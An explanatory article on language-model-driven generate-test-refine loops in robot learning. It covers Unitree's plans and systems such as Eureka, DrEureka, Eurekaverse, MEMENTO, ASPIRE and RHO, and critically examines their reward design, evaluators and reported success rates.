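# Automated generate-test-refine loops in robot learning, and whether they amount to self-improvement

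## What is a generate-test-refine loop in robotics?

A generate-test-refine loop is a cycle in which an AI system proposes a change to how a robot behaves, tries the change in simulation or on a real machine, and uses the result to make its next proposal. The proposal can be a new control program, new code for scoring the robot's practice, or new data for it to learn from. Engineers have always developed robots by editing, testing and editing again. Since 2023, researchers have handed more and more of that work to large language models, which at first wrote scoring code for simulated robots and by 2026 were running experiments on groups of real ones. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that a general-purpose AI agent itself operated the robot in 4.5% of the robotics papers from October 2026, compared with roughly 1% at the start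 of that year.

Unitree Robotics, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, wants to develop its machines with a generate-test-refine loop. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, described the plan at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026. According to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026), AI models would search research papers, write control code, test it in a simulator and then deploy it on physical robots. AI systems and human engineers would evaluate the results and feed their assessments into the next round. Wang spoke of "even enabling robots to evolve themselves", though the word "evolve" is open to dispute.

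*王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* ("Wang Xingxing's first public speech since the listing"; 陈, 2026), an edited transcript, shows how much people still do. Unitree's staff set the rules, constraints and tools, and pass on their own experience. The AI then searches online for papers and open-source projects and writes the code. After the test on a real robot, AI models do part of the scoring and people do the rest because, Wang said, a person can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

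He called all of this preliminary research and the diagram he showed "the simplest example". His only claim about the present was that AI coding programs already do a decent job of writing simple learning algorithms for robots. He expects development to become much more efficient and each round much quicker once the whole system runs, but China Daily's account of the speech includes no measured results. In the same speech, he said that Unitree's robots are less efficient than people even at simple assembly and must be retrained for each new task.

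Wang expected the loop to get stronger over time because it could use more varied data and because more robots in service would return more test results. 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026), the original publication of the transcript, gives a growing stock of skills as another reason. Wang also expected the loop to improve whenever the general AI models that drive it improved. That last gain would come from the companies that build those models, regardless of what Unitree's robots had learned.

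By October the claims had grown stronger, partly because of how the press reported them. Wang spoke on 22 October at Unitree's own conference in Hangzhou, and the South China Morning Post reported the speech. According to Российская газета's summary of that report, *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие* (2026), he called the loop the company's most important project of the year. He said that engineers used to write and debug code by hand, which was inefficient, and that he expected AI models to take over most of the planning and debugging and so reduce the need for human intervention. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, citing the same Post report, says the robots improve "without any input from human engineers". Wang's quoted words do not go that far, and such a claim would contradict his August account. Two weeks later he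 was more cautious, saying that automated self-improvement has moved more slowly in robotics, including at Unitree, than in large AI models, which need less human help to collect data, train and measure themselves, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). He added that Unitree could afford 10,000 robots for testing.

Wang also forecasts a "ChatGPT moment" for robots, when a robot can complete about 80% of the tasks that people give it by voice or text, in about 80% of unfamiliar settings. *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in 2025 he expected this within five years at the latest. In July 2026 he told Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, that it could take two to ten years, and he kept to that range in August. But at an industry fair in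 Shanghai in mid-October he gave a range of one to two years, according to *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (闫, 2026). For the Hangzhou speech, Российская газета reports one to two years, while the headline of 企业家杂志's *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天* (2026) gives two to three. In Shanghai his reason was OpenAI's GPT-6, which Unitree was testing on various robots with results he called very good, and he did not point to anything the development loop had produced.

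### How robots get their behaviour now

A robot needs a policy, a program or neural network that turns what the robot senses into actions. In the oldest method, an engineer writes the policy by hand. To pick up a part, the program finds the part in the camera image, moves the gripper above it, lowers the gripper and closes it. A lower-level controller compares each joint's actual angle with the commanded one many times a second and corrects the difference. This method is fast and reliable on a production line, where parts arrive in the same place every time, but it fails in situations the engineer did not foresee.

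Imitation learning replaces the written program with examples. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records each camera image and the motion the person commanded. Training then adjusts the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output, until the network produces similar motions from similar images. The large modern version, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs robot motions. It usually starts from a network already trained on images and text.

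According to 陈's transcript, Unitree gathers data and trains its robot mainly in one meeting room, where a single model handles seven or eight tidying tasks, rather slowly. Wang said that AI models with enough data from a fixed scene succeed nearly 100% of the time, a remark 卢 (2026) also reported in *宇树科技董事长王兴兴：正在推动物理AI机器人自进化*. Wang also said that the rate drops sharply when the object or the room changes. In his view, the failure tends to come in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, when the hand is almost in the right place but the model cannot correct the small remaining error.

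Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The robot tries actions, a piece of code called the reward function scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the total score. Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. An engineer might write the reward at each moment as

$$r = -d + 5o,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres from hand to handle and $o$ is how far the drawer has opened. The term $-d$ draws the hand towards the handle, and $5o$ pays for pulling. Choosing these terms and weights takes trial and error, since with a badly chosen reward the robot may learn to rest its hand on the handle and stay there.

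Reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, so most of it happens in simulation, where a computer runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. A policy that works in simulation may still fail on the physical robot. Roboticists call this difference in performance the sim-to-real gap, and a simulation that looks right does not necessarily close it. Dong and colleagues describe clinic rooms that researchers rebuilt from photographs, where moving one device slightly could determine whether a robot arm reached the device's screen.

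All three methods take up people's time. Someone has to collect the demonstrations or write and rewrite the reward, and someone has to watch each rollout (one attempt at a task, with its recorded observations, actions and outcome) and judge whether it succeeded. On a real robot, someone also has to reset the scene to its starting condition, for example by closing the drawer, picking up the cup and putting the arm back. If an attempt takes two minutes and a reset takes one, a robot gets through at most 20 attempts an hour with a person standing beside it throughout. As Dong and colleagues point out, if nobody notices a failed reset, the next attempt starts from the wrong state and enters the training data or the test results under a false label. A simulator needs no manual reset because a program can set its state directly.

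### One turn of the loop

The AI that takes over this work is usually a foundation model, a large pretrained model such as GPT-6 Astra that handles language and images. The model alone only turns input into output. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools (a camera feed, a simulator, a command that moves the arm) and a memory of earlier attempts. The harness also contains control logic that determines when to call the model, how to check its work and when to stop. A coding agent is a foundation model in a harness that lets it write, run and revise code over many steps.

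Suppose the arm opens the drawer in 12 of 20 attempts. The coding agent reads the logs and finds that in most failures the gripper slipped off the handle. It proposes a change, perhaps a line that closes the gripper harder before pulling. It runs the new program first in the simulator, where a crash can't damage the robot, and then on the real arm. After each attempt, a verifier decides whether the drawer is open. In simulation, this can be a line of code that reads the drawer's exact position. On the real arm, it may be a sensor, a vision model looking at a photograph, or a person. After a reset, the arm tries again. After the last attempt, an acceptance rule decides whether to keep the new program or go back to the old one, and the agent starts the next round with the new logs in its memory.

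A generate-test-refine loop changes something that later attempts use. A robot that misses a handle, notices and reaches again is instead correcting itself within one task, and if the system stores nothing from the episode, the correction won't affect later attempts.

Dong and colleagues write the loop in a general form. Let $x_k$ be the part of the system that changes in cycle $k$, and let $\xi_k$ be the experience from that cycle, the rollouts with their outcomes. Let $\Phi_k$ be the improvement process, the machinery that forms, tests and accepts changes. Then

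$$x_{k+1} = \mathcal{U}_{\Phi_k}(x_k;\, \xi_k), \qquad \text{kept only if } J(x_{k+1}) \ge J(x_k).$$

Here $\mathcal{U}_{\Phi_k}$ is the update that the improvement process forms from the experience, and $J$ is a success rate. If the verifier gives $c(\tau_i) = 1$ when rollout $\tau_i$ succeeds and $0$ when it fails, then over $N$ tasks

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\tau_i).$$

The loop keeps the new version if it does at least as well as the old one. Dong and colleagues also require $J$ to be measured on later tasks that weren't used to form the change. Otherwise an agent could score perfectly by tuning its program to one drawer in one position, without learning anything that applies to other drawers. Tasks or starting conditions that developers set aside for this purpose are called held-out tasks.

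Many real systems apply a weaker rule, and some keep a change if the code compiles. Even the strict rule is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. Suppose the new drawer program succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts and the old one succeeded in 12 of 20. The success rate has risen by 15 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 15 points, so the increase could easily be due to luck.

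### What the loop can change

$x$ can stand for very different things. The simplest is the robot's own program, as in the drawer example. It is text, so an agent can rewrite it in seconds and an engineer can read what changed. The reward and training code is also text, but editing it affects the robot only after a policy has trained under the new version, which may take hours. Dong and colleagues count this code as part of the improvement process $\Phi$, along with the verifiers and the programs that generate practice tasks. This classification matters for deciding whether a system has improved its own improvement process, which is a stricter test than whether it has become better at opening drawers.

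Stored skills and memory can change without any change to the neural networks. A skill library keeps tested programs or instructions, so a routine for gripping a drawer handle can be reused when the next task involves a cupboard. Memory may be just a note that a certain handle is slippery, which the harness adds to the model's input when relevant.

Training changes network weights, but which network is trained depends on the loop. The policy that moves the arm may learn from its own attempts every night while the foundation model that supervises it stays frozen. A loop can also update the foundation model.

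The simulator can change as well, for example when real attempts show that its drawers slide too easily. In Agentic RSR, a system that Dong and colleagues describe, an agent refines a simulated scene built from a video of the workspace until a separate program finds that its colours and depths match real views closely enough. A coding agent then develops the robot's policy inside that scene, and the policy succeeds about as often on the real robot as in the simulation. Finally, an agent can change the robot's body by proposing a different gripper or a new hand-held tool and testing it on the task.

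The foundation model's role while the robot is moving also varies, and it affects the robot's speed. The model may give a short instruction to a VLA, which then acts on its own until something calls the model again. It may write a program that runs from start to finish, and be called again only if the program fails. Or it may issue the low-level movement commands itself, as researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 do in 2026. The robot then has to wait for the model at every step. Dong and colleagues consider this direct control still unreliable, especially for precise or fast, dynamic movements.

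### Where the success rates come from

Researchers can compare one team's $J$ with another's only if both teams use the same tasks, and much of the evidence about these loops comes from four test suites. LIBERO-PRO tests whether a policy has learned the task or memorised the scene by altering the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in LIBERO, an older suite of simulated manipulation tasks. RoboCasa365 measures how well a policy performs across 365 everyday tasks in many different simulated kitchens. RoboDojo compares general-purpose robot policies on a shared set of manipulation tasks. RoboTwin measures how well two-armed robots handle objects in simulation, including when the clutter, lighting and background change.

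## How do language models write and revise a robot's training in simulation?

The reward function was the first part of training that language models took over. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the resulting rewards suboptimal.

Early systems gave the model little freedom. Language to Rewards, from 2023, calls a language model twice. The first call fills in a template that describes the motion, for example how high the robot's torso should be. The second converts that description into calls to reward functions that engineers have already written, so the model can set a target height or speed but can't add new kinds of reward. Text2Reward, from the same year, has the model write free-form code, but it relies on worked examples and human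 feedback on the results. Eureka needs no templates, worked examples or human feedback.

### One cycle of Eureka

A run starts from a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the source code of the simulated environment. A script cuts the code down to the part that defines what the robot senses and does, so that the model knows which variables it can use. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 ran.

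Each working candidate trains its own policy in Isaac Gym, a fast simulator that runs on graphics processors. A scoring program then grades the policy. The people who built the task wrote this program, which Ma and colleagues call the fitness function, $F$. For the humanoid it measures forward progress, and for a drawer it checks whether the drawer is open. Eureka searches for the reward code $R$ that maximises

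$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R)),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces in the simulator $M$ when it trains on $R$. Training on $F$ directly often fails. A pair of robot hands that has never opened a bottle scores zero on every attempt, and the learning algorithm has no way to tell which attempt came closest. $R$ has to reward the intermediate steps.

A score alone doesn't help GPT-4 much, so the prompt requires every reward function to return its separate terms along with the total. Eureka records the value of each term at regular points during training. It lists these values as text, then adds the task score and fixed advice to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, rescale or replace a term that barely changes, and shrink a term that is much larger than the others. This text, which Ma and colleagues call "reward reflection", goes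 into the next prompt with the round's best reward function, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions.

The cycle runs for five rounds, and Eureka keeps the best reward function from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, producing 400 candidates per task. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

### A reward before and after revision

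The *Eureka* paper prints several revisions in full. One is for a simulated Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation, then to another, and so on. GPT-4's first reward had a single term,

$$r_1 = e^{-20\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is zero when the object matches the target and grows with the mismatch. In training, the term rose quickly from 0.03 to 0.31 and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of targets reached in a row climbed from zero to about nine. GPT-4 called the term "mostly adequate", pointed out that the length of the attempts varied a lot, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast:

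$$r_2 = e^{-20\delta} - p, \qquad p = \begin{cases} e^{-10(\omega - 5)} & \text{if } \omega > 5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\omega$ is the object's speed of rotation. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

But the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, when it should grow. It is close to 1 just above the threshold and falls to about 0.00005 at $\omega = 6$, so the policy receives almost no penalty when the object spins fast. The score may have risen for some other reason, or by luck, since Eureka trains only one policy per intermediate candidate and then picks the best of 16. The loop checks only whether the new policy scores higher, not whether GPT-4's reasoning was sound, so it can keep a useful change that GPT-4 made for a bad reason, or a change that scored higher by luck.

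On the humanoid task the statistics pointed to a plainer fault. GPT-4 had written

$$r = e^{v} + e^{h},$$

with $v$ the forward speed and $h$ the height of the torso. By the end of training the speed term had grown to about 204, while the height term had stayed near 3.3 throughout, so the humanoid gained almost nothing by staying upright. GPT-4 replaced $v$ with $v/5$, which at the same speed cuts the first term to about 3. It also added a cost for energetic movement, and the score went from 3.79 to 4.37. Even here one edit was doubtful, because GPT-4 divided $h$ by 10 as well, and that makes the height term flatter still.

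### Were the rewards better than people's?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone, an arm and several hands. They reported that its rewards outperformed those written by the tasks' expert designers on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The 83% figure is 24 of 29 tasks. According to the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on those 24, so some may be ties. For the 52% figure, Ma and colleagues measured how much each reward improved on training with $F$ alone and set the human reward's improvement to 1. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few of Eureka's scores were very large.

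One of the large scores, 11.98, came from a task like the drawer in the previous section. Eureka's reward included the term $e^{20o}$, where $o$ is how far the drawer has opened. At 0.39 metres, which counts as success, this term equals about 2,400, while the two terms for reaching and gripping the handle never exceed 1. An engineer might well have rejected such a lopsided formula. Its correlation with the human-written reward was negative (−0.30), so moments that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

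The comparison put Eureka at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But it also favored Eureka, because Ma and colleagues used $F$ both to pick Eureka's winner from hundreds of candidates and to decide the final comparison. They trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the role of luck, but they used no held-out tasks. I think the result shows that GPT-4, given a fast simulator and a reliable score, matched or beat experts at writing rewards for tasks that people had already set up.

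Ma and colleagues also tested how much the feedback contributed. When they removed the statistics on individual reward terms, the average normalised score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger drops for robots with many joints. GPT-4 still received the task score in this test, so the drop measures only what those statistics added. In a second test, 32 candidates written in a single round did worse than two rounds of 16, so revising helped more than generating more candidates in the first round.

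*When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a 2026 paper, found much larger gains from revision, though mostly in grid-world puzzles rather than robot tasks. The first reward functions usually failed because they gave the learner too much reward or used the task's programming interface incorrectly. Revision guided by training diagnostics raised the success rate from 2.3% to 97.6% on one puzzle and from 31.2% to 86.7% on another, though results varied widely between repeated runs.

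Some goals are hard to express as a score. Ma and colleagues also replaced the automatic feedback with a person's plain-language comments on how the humanoid ran. The resulting runner was slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one Eureka had produced from the score.

### Randomised physics and the real robot

Eureka's policies ran only in simulation. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy trained with plain Eureka had a forward speed of zero when tested on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. A search based only on simulated scores tends to favour policies that overwork the motors or move unnaturally, because neither does any harm in the simulator.

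DrEureka first asks GPT-4 for a reward that also includes safety terms for stability and smooth movement, then runs the Eureka search as before. It then addresses the sim-to-real gap through domain randomisation, an older technique in which the simulator varies properties such as friction, mass and motor strength during training. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real values, which nobody knows exactly.

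Choosing the ranges is difficult. If they are too wide, the policy learns badly or uses too much force. DrEureka takes the policy from the first stage and tests it in simulation while changing one physical property at a time. The lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds become the limits for that property. GPT-4 then selects which properties to vary and a range for each within these limits. For bounciness, it chose the lower half of the range, explaining that the task did not involve bouncing. GPT-4 writes 16 configurations, and DrEureka trains a new policy on each.

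The Go1 had to walk along a 5-metre track at a target speed of 2 metres per second. The table gives the averages on the real robot.

| Training set-up | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges from GPT-4 without tested limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
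| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 policies | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Most of the improvement from zero came from the safer reward, and randomisation added a smaller gain. GPT-4's knowledge of physics was not enough to choose good randomisation ranges without tests in simulation. When it chose ranges without the tested limits, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily that Ma and colleagues scored them as zero. The average row is the fairer comparison with the human design, because the best policy is only known after trying all 16 on the robot.

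The method also worked on a low-cost robot hand that had to rotate a cube. In 20 seconds, DrEureka's best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians, against 3.24 for the human design. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians but dropped the cube sooner. The researchers also had the Go1 balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing design to copy. The robot stayed up for about 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, loosely strapped to a person for support, and for more than four minutes outdoors with its speed limited.

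The real robot gave the loop no feedback. GPT-4 had finished revising the reward and choosing the ranges before any policy reached the hardware. Ma and colleagues name adjustment from real-world feedback as a possible improvement. They compared DrEureka with two older methods that test policies on the robot and adjust the ranges after each batch. The better of these reached 1.46 metres per second and took 10 hours, against 3 hours for DrEureka, so at this scale real feedback did not make up for a poorer way of choosing ranges. Leaving out real feedback also kept half-finished policies off the robot. But a loop that runs only in simulation can't respond to errors that the simulator doesn't reproduce, which is one reason later systems moved the loop onto hardware.

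### Generated tasks and obstacle courses

Before a robot can practise in simulation, someone also has to choose a task, find three-dimensional models of the objects and arrange them in a scene. *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) automates these steps with GPT-4. The system picks an object from a list, such as a microwave, and GPT-4 proposes a task that uses it, such as heating a bowl of soup. GPT-4 lists the other objects the scene needs, the system searches for them in a database of more than 800,000 models, and a vision model rejects unsuitable matches. GPT-4 then sets each object's size and position and makes sure, for instance, that a door the robot must open starts closed.

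Next, GPT-4 splits the task into steps and chooses how the robot should learn each one. Moving the arm to the microwave calls for motion planning, which computes a collision-free path, while turning a knob calls for reinforcement learning with a reward that GPT-4 writes. The system runs the learning algorithm eight times on each step and starts the next step from the best result. Wang and colleagues made the physical task simpler by giving the arm a suction cup instead of fingers.

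RoboGen can produce new tasks indefinitely, but it varies them by sampling a different object or example. The robot's success or failure at learning one task doesn't affect which task RoboGen proposes next. RoboGen therefore generates and tests, but does little refinement from one task to the next.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added that connection in *Eurekaverse*, to train a Go1 for parkour, which means climbing boxes, jumping gaps and crossing ramps. A robot that cannot yet walk well learns nothing from a course full of high boxes, and small steps stop being useful once it has mastered them, so trainers use a curriculum, a sequence of environments that become harder as the policy improves. In Eurekaverse, GPT-4o writes each course as a program that sets the height of the ground at every point and places eight goals along the way.

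In each round, eight policies train in parallel on different sets of courses. The system then tests every policy on all the courses and usually starts the next round from the best policy. GPT-4o receives the courses that produced the best policy, along with training statistics, and writes variations on them. Five rounds took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in GPT-4o fees.

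The evaluation was stricter than Eureka's because it used 20 types of obstacle withheld from GPT-4o, each at 10 levels of difficulty. The final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on courses that people had designed, and came close to a policy trained directly on the test obstacles. Feedback mattered here too, because when GPT-4o had to make the courses harder each time without any information about the policy, performance kept pace in the early rounds and then declined as the courses stopped matching the robot's abilities.

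On the real Go1, the Eurekaverse policy jumped gaps of up to 75 centimetres, climbed boxes over 50 centimetres high and walked up a 30-degree ramp. The policy trained on human-designed courses damaged the robot on the ramp, and Liang and colleagues stopped its remaining ramp trials. As with DrEureka, these trials came after the last revision.

### Revising the evaluator

Eureka and its successors rely on people for a score that ranks attempts. Such a score is hard to write for long tasks, and a simple check for success gives every unfinished attempt a zero. REvolve, a 2025 successor to Eureka, used human feedback as the score. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write and revise the scoring program. This affects more of the loop than a new reward does, because every later change is kept or rejected based on the scoring program's output.

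MEMENTO also shows how the target of the search has shifted since 2023. It searches for a control program that runs the robot directly, with no neural network to train. Before that search, it builds an evaluator. An initial control program makes 10 attempts at the task, and GPT-5.2 writes eight evaluators that each turn the records of those attempts into a score between 0 and 1 and a set of more detailed measurements. A language model then makes 10 separate judgements, and GPT-5.2 proposes changes to the evaluator that wins a majority of them. After five rounds, the system keeps the winning evaluator and stops changing it.

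The search for a control program begins only after that. In each of five rounds, GPT-5.2 makes 10 small edits in sequence, using a list of the edits that have already failed. It also writes 10 larger revisions and four programs that combine the best of both. Every candidate gets 10 attempts, and the highest-scoring program starts the next round.

One test was the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a simulated robot arm had to move a stack of four cubes in 15 steps without placing a larger cube on a smaller one. In the other test, a simulated household robot had to put an apple in a microwave, switch it on and put bread in the fridge. Averaged over three runs, the final programs succeeded in 97% of attempts at the puzzle and 100% of attempts at the kitchen task. When Sygkounas and colleagues used a single unrevised evaluator in each run, the same search never completed either task.

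That difference is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because the full method wrote 40 evaluators and voted on them five times, while the comparison used the first one written. Writing 40 at once and picking the best might have done as well. The judges also saw only how each evaluator scored the initial attempts, not whether it led to better programs. The evaluators' scores correlated strongly with actual success (0.92 for the puzzle and 0.87 for the kitchen), even though the search for programs never used the success rate. This is better evidence that the evaluators worked. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the evaluator leaves another gap, because a later program may fail in ways that the initial attempts did not show.

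The older methods were also adapted to write control programs, with the same evaluator and number of candidates. Eureka's method, which rewrites the best program afresh each time, never succeeded at either task, while REvolve's reached 53% on the puzzle and 40% in the kitchen. MEMENTO's programs carried over fairly well to held-out conditions, with 63% success when cylinders replaced the cubes and 78% in unfamiliar kitchens. This required variety in training, as programs developed in one kitchen instead of three worked in only two or three of 29 kitchens.

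Sygkounas and colleagues then ran the best puzzle program on a physical arm, where it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials. The one failure came from a perception error. Before the trials, a language model had adjusted some of the program's numerical constants in three steps, this time using feedback from the real robot, but the program's logic stayed as it was in simulation.

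## How can a robot improve by having its program rewritten?

MEMENTO's control programs are an example of an approach called code as policy. Such a program calls ready-made functions for seeing and moving, and its own logic decides what to do with the results. For the drawer task, the core of such a program might be:

```
handle = locate("drawer handle")
move_to(handle)
close_gripper()
pull(distance=0.4)
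```

Rewriting the program leaves the vision model behind `locate` and the motion planner behind `move_to` unchanged. If the drawer remains shut, a log of the four calls shows how far the attempt got. Perhaps `locate` returned a point on the wrong drawer, or `move_to` found no safe path to the handle. A coding agent can then change one line and run the program again. A VLA has no such line to edit, so correcting the same failure usually takes new data and more training.

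### From Code as Policies to CaP-X

Code as Policies, a 2022 system, had a language model turn an instruction into a short program built from functions that engineers had supplied. In early systems of this kind, some functions carried out much of a task on their own. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, cite one that stacks a list of objects in order, and argue that the early results leave it unclear how much the language model contributed. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, added a skill library of programs that had worked.

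Fu and colleagues had 12 models write robot programs. On seven simulated tasks, the programs succeeded less often as the researchers replaced convenient functions with basic ones, which only outline an object in an image or compute joint angles. Seven of the researchers wrote their own programs from the same basic functions and succeeded in 88.5% of trials, more than any model. However, they could debug their programs before the test, while each model had a single try.

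Most models improved when they could run some code, read the printed values and error messages, and then write more. Adding raw camera images made the results worse, but a second model's written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues built these findings into CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes a new program for each attempt and corrects it during the attempt. Its skill library is fixed in advance, so a correction it finds in one attempt doesn't help with the next.

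### How ASPIRE repairs a program

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from NVIDIA and several universities that does keep its corrections. A coordinator assigns a coding agent to each task. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, writes a program, runs it in a simulator and reads the execution trace. For every perception, planning and control call, the trace records the inputs, the outputs, any error status, and images from just before and after.

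In one household task, a simulated robot had to drive up to a radio and pick it up, but never reached it. The trace showed that the vision function had returned the radio's position and that the navigation function had then repeatedly reported a planning error. The agent checked the coordinates and found that the program was sending the robot to a spot within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the planner rules out to avoid collisions. The agent left the vision and grasping code alone and added a routine that tries several directions of approach. The robot then picked up the radio. If the agent had been told only that the task failed, it would have had no reason to suspect navigation more than grasping.

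A repair has to work on a set of practice scenes before ASPIRE can store it as a skill. The skill is usually written guidance rather than a complete program. It describes the signs of the failure, when the repair applies and how to make it, sometimes with a sketch of the code. The radio repair became a skill called "Multi-Angle Approach", for use when planning errors keep occurring near an obstacle. Before a skill enters the library, a second agent tries the original task with it, and the coordinator admits the skill only if this agent also succeeds. ASPIRE never repeats the check, and Lu and colleagues warn that an old entry may later mislead an agent.

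An agent that keeps patching one program can get stuck with a bad strategy. ASPIRE therefore adds an evolutionary search, which generates many variants and builds on the best. Let $r(P)$ be the score of program $P$ on the practice scenes and $P^*$ the best program so far. In each round, the agent reads the three best programs and the traces of their failures, then writes $K$ new candidates $P_1, \dots, P_K$. If $P_k$ is the best of these, then

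$$P^* \leftarrow P_k \quad \text{only if } r(P_k) > r(P^*).$$

The search stops when $r(P^*)$ reaches a set threshold or the rounds run out. ASPIRE then runs $P^*$ once on held-out scenes. On LIBERO-PRO, for example, the agent practises on 15 arrangements of each task and the test uses 50 others. The language model's weights and the set of available functions stay frozen throughout. ASPIRE keeps the task programs and the skills.

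### What the stored skills added

On LIBERO-PRO, the basic coding agent succeeded in 14% of tests. Adding the execution engine and the skill library raised this to 62%, and adding the evolutionary search raised it to 72%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out that the engine and library were added together, so the 48-point gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another experiment better isolates the effect of the library. Lu and colleagues let ASPIRE collect skills from 0, 25, 50 or 90 mostly short tasks, then tested it on longer tasks it had never practised. The agent had to write a single program for each task, with no debugging. With the full library, these programs succeeded in 31% of tests, against 4% for CaP-Agent0, which could reason and retry during every attempt. Success rose with the size of the library while the model and the functions stayed the same, so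 the stored skills probably caused much of the gain. However, the new tasks came from the same family of simulated tasks as the old ones, and a 31% success rate is too low to be of much practical use.

A better language model made a larger difference. On ten LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 56% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 99%, both starting with an empty library and working without the evolutionary search. Across three suites of LIBERO-PRO tasks, the search raised Opus 4.6's success rate by as much as 34 percentage points, but it added at most 2 for the newest models, which had few failures left to repair. The search still helped on some of the hardest tasks. With Claude Opus 5, it raised the success rate for putting a mug in a microwave from 0% to 42%.

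The newer models also found different strategies. One task was to put a book under a shelf, in a gap too low for a robot hand holding the book upright. A person controlling the robot had tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet, stalled there and never succeeded. Opus 5.5 knocked the book flat without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked in 68% of tests.

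Lu and colleagues also moved skills from simulation to a real two-armed robot with a different body and different functions. They gave three selected skills to GPT-5.5 as written guidance, but the agent still had to write and debug a program on the real robot. The table compares how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) the agent used up to its first success. Where it never succeeded, the number is its whole debugging budget.

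| Task | Tokens without the skill (millions) | Tokens with the skill (millions) | Successes without | Successes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.65 | 5.11 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Lift a drinks can | 61.94 | 6.58 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.92 | 81.67 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

According to NVIDIA's project page, *Auto Discover /skills for Robots*, the success counts come from held-out trials of the first program that worked. The saving ranges from about 40% to about 90%. The experiment covered only three tasks, and the researchers picked skills to match them, so it doesn't show how often an agent would find a useful skill in the library by itself.

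The real robot also learned while working. GPT-6 Astra used the two arms to solve a Rubik's Cube, with a conventional solver available to work out the moves. It failed in its first, 51-minute session and solved the cube in each of the next two sessions. The average time per completed face turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then to 3, as the agent wrote down how to support two layers, turn the third and recover from a slip. All three sessions were part of one continuing conversation, so the agent could also draw on its earlier work. A person gave it initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between sessions.

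### Search before deployment or think during the task

*RHO*, short for Robotics Harness Optimization (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), searches for a better program before the robot starts work. A coding agent revises a whole codebase, which has separate files for choosing the task, recognising objects, gripping and retrying. One repair may require changes to several files, because changing the coordinate system that a grasp uses, for instance, can break the check that follows the grasp.

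In each round, the agent edits a parent version to make a child, running tests in the simulator as it works. Both versions then attempt the same small batch of practice tasks, and the child passes if it earns a higher total reward than its parent. The batch rarely holds more than two attempts, because larger ones made progress too difficult. A poor child can therefore pass by luck, so RHO uses a larger validation set to test the children that pass. It keeps versions that are good at only some of the tasks, since a later edit may combine their strengths. Finally, it picks the version with the best average validation score and freezes it. On the seven CaP-X tasks, the language model plays no part once the robot starts work.

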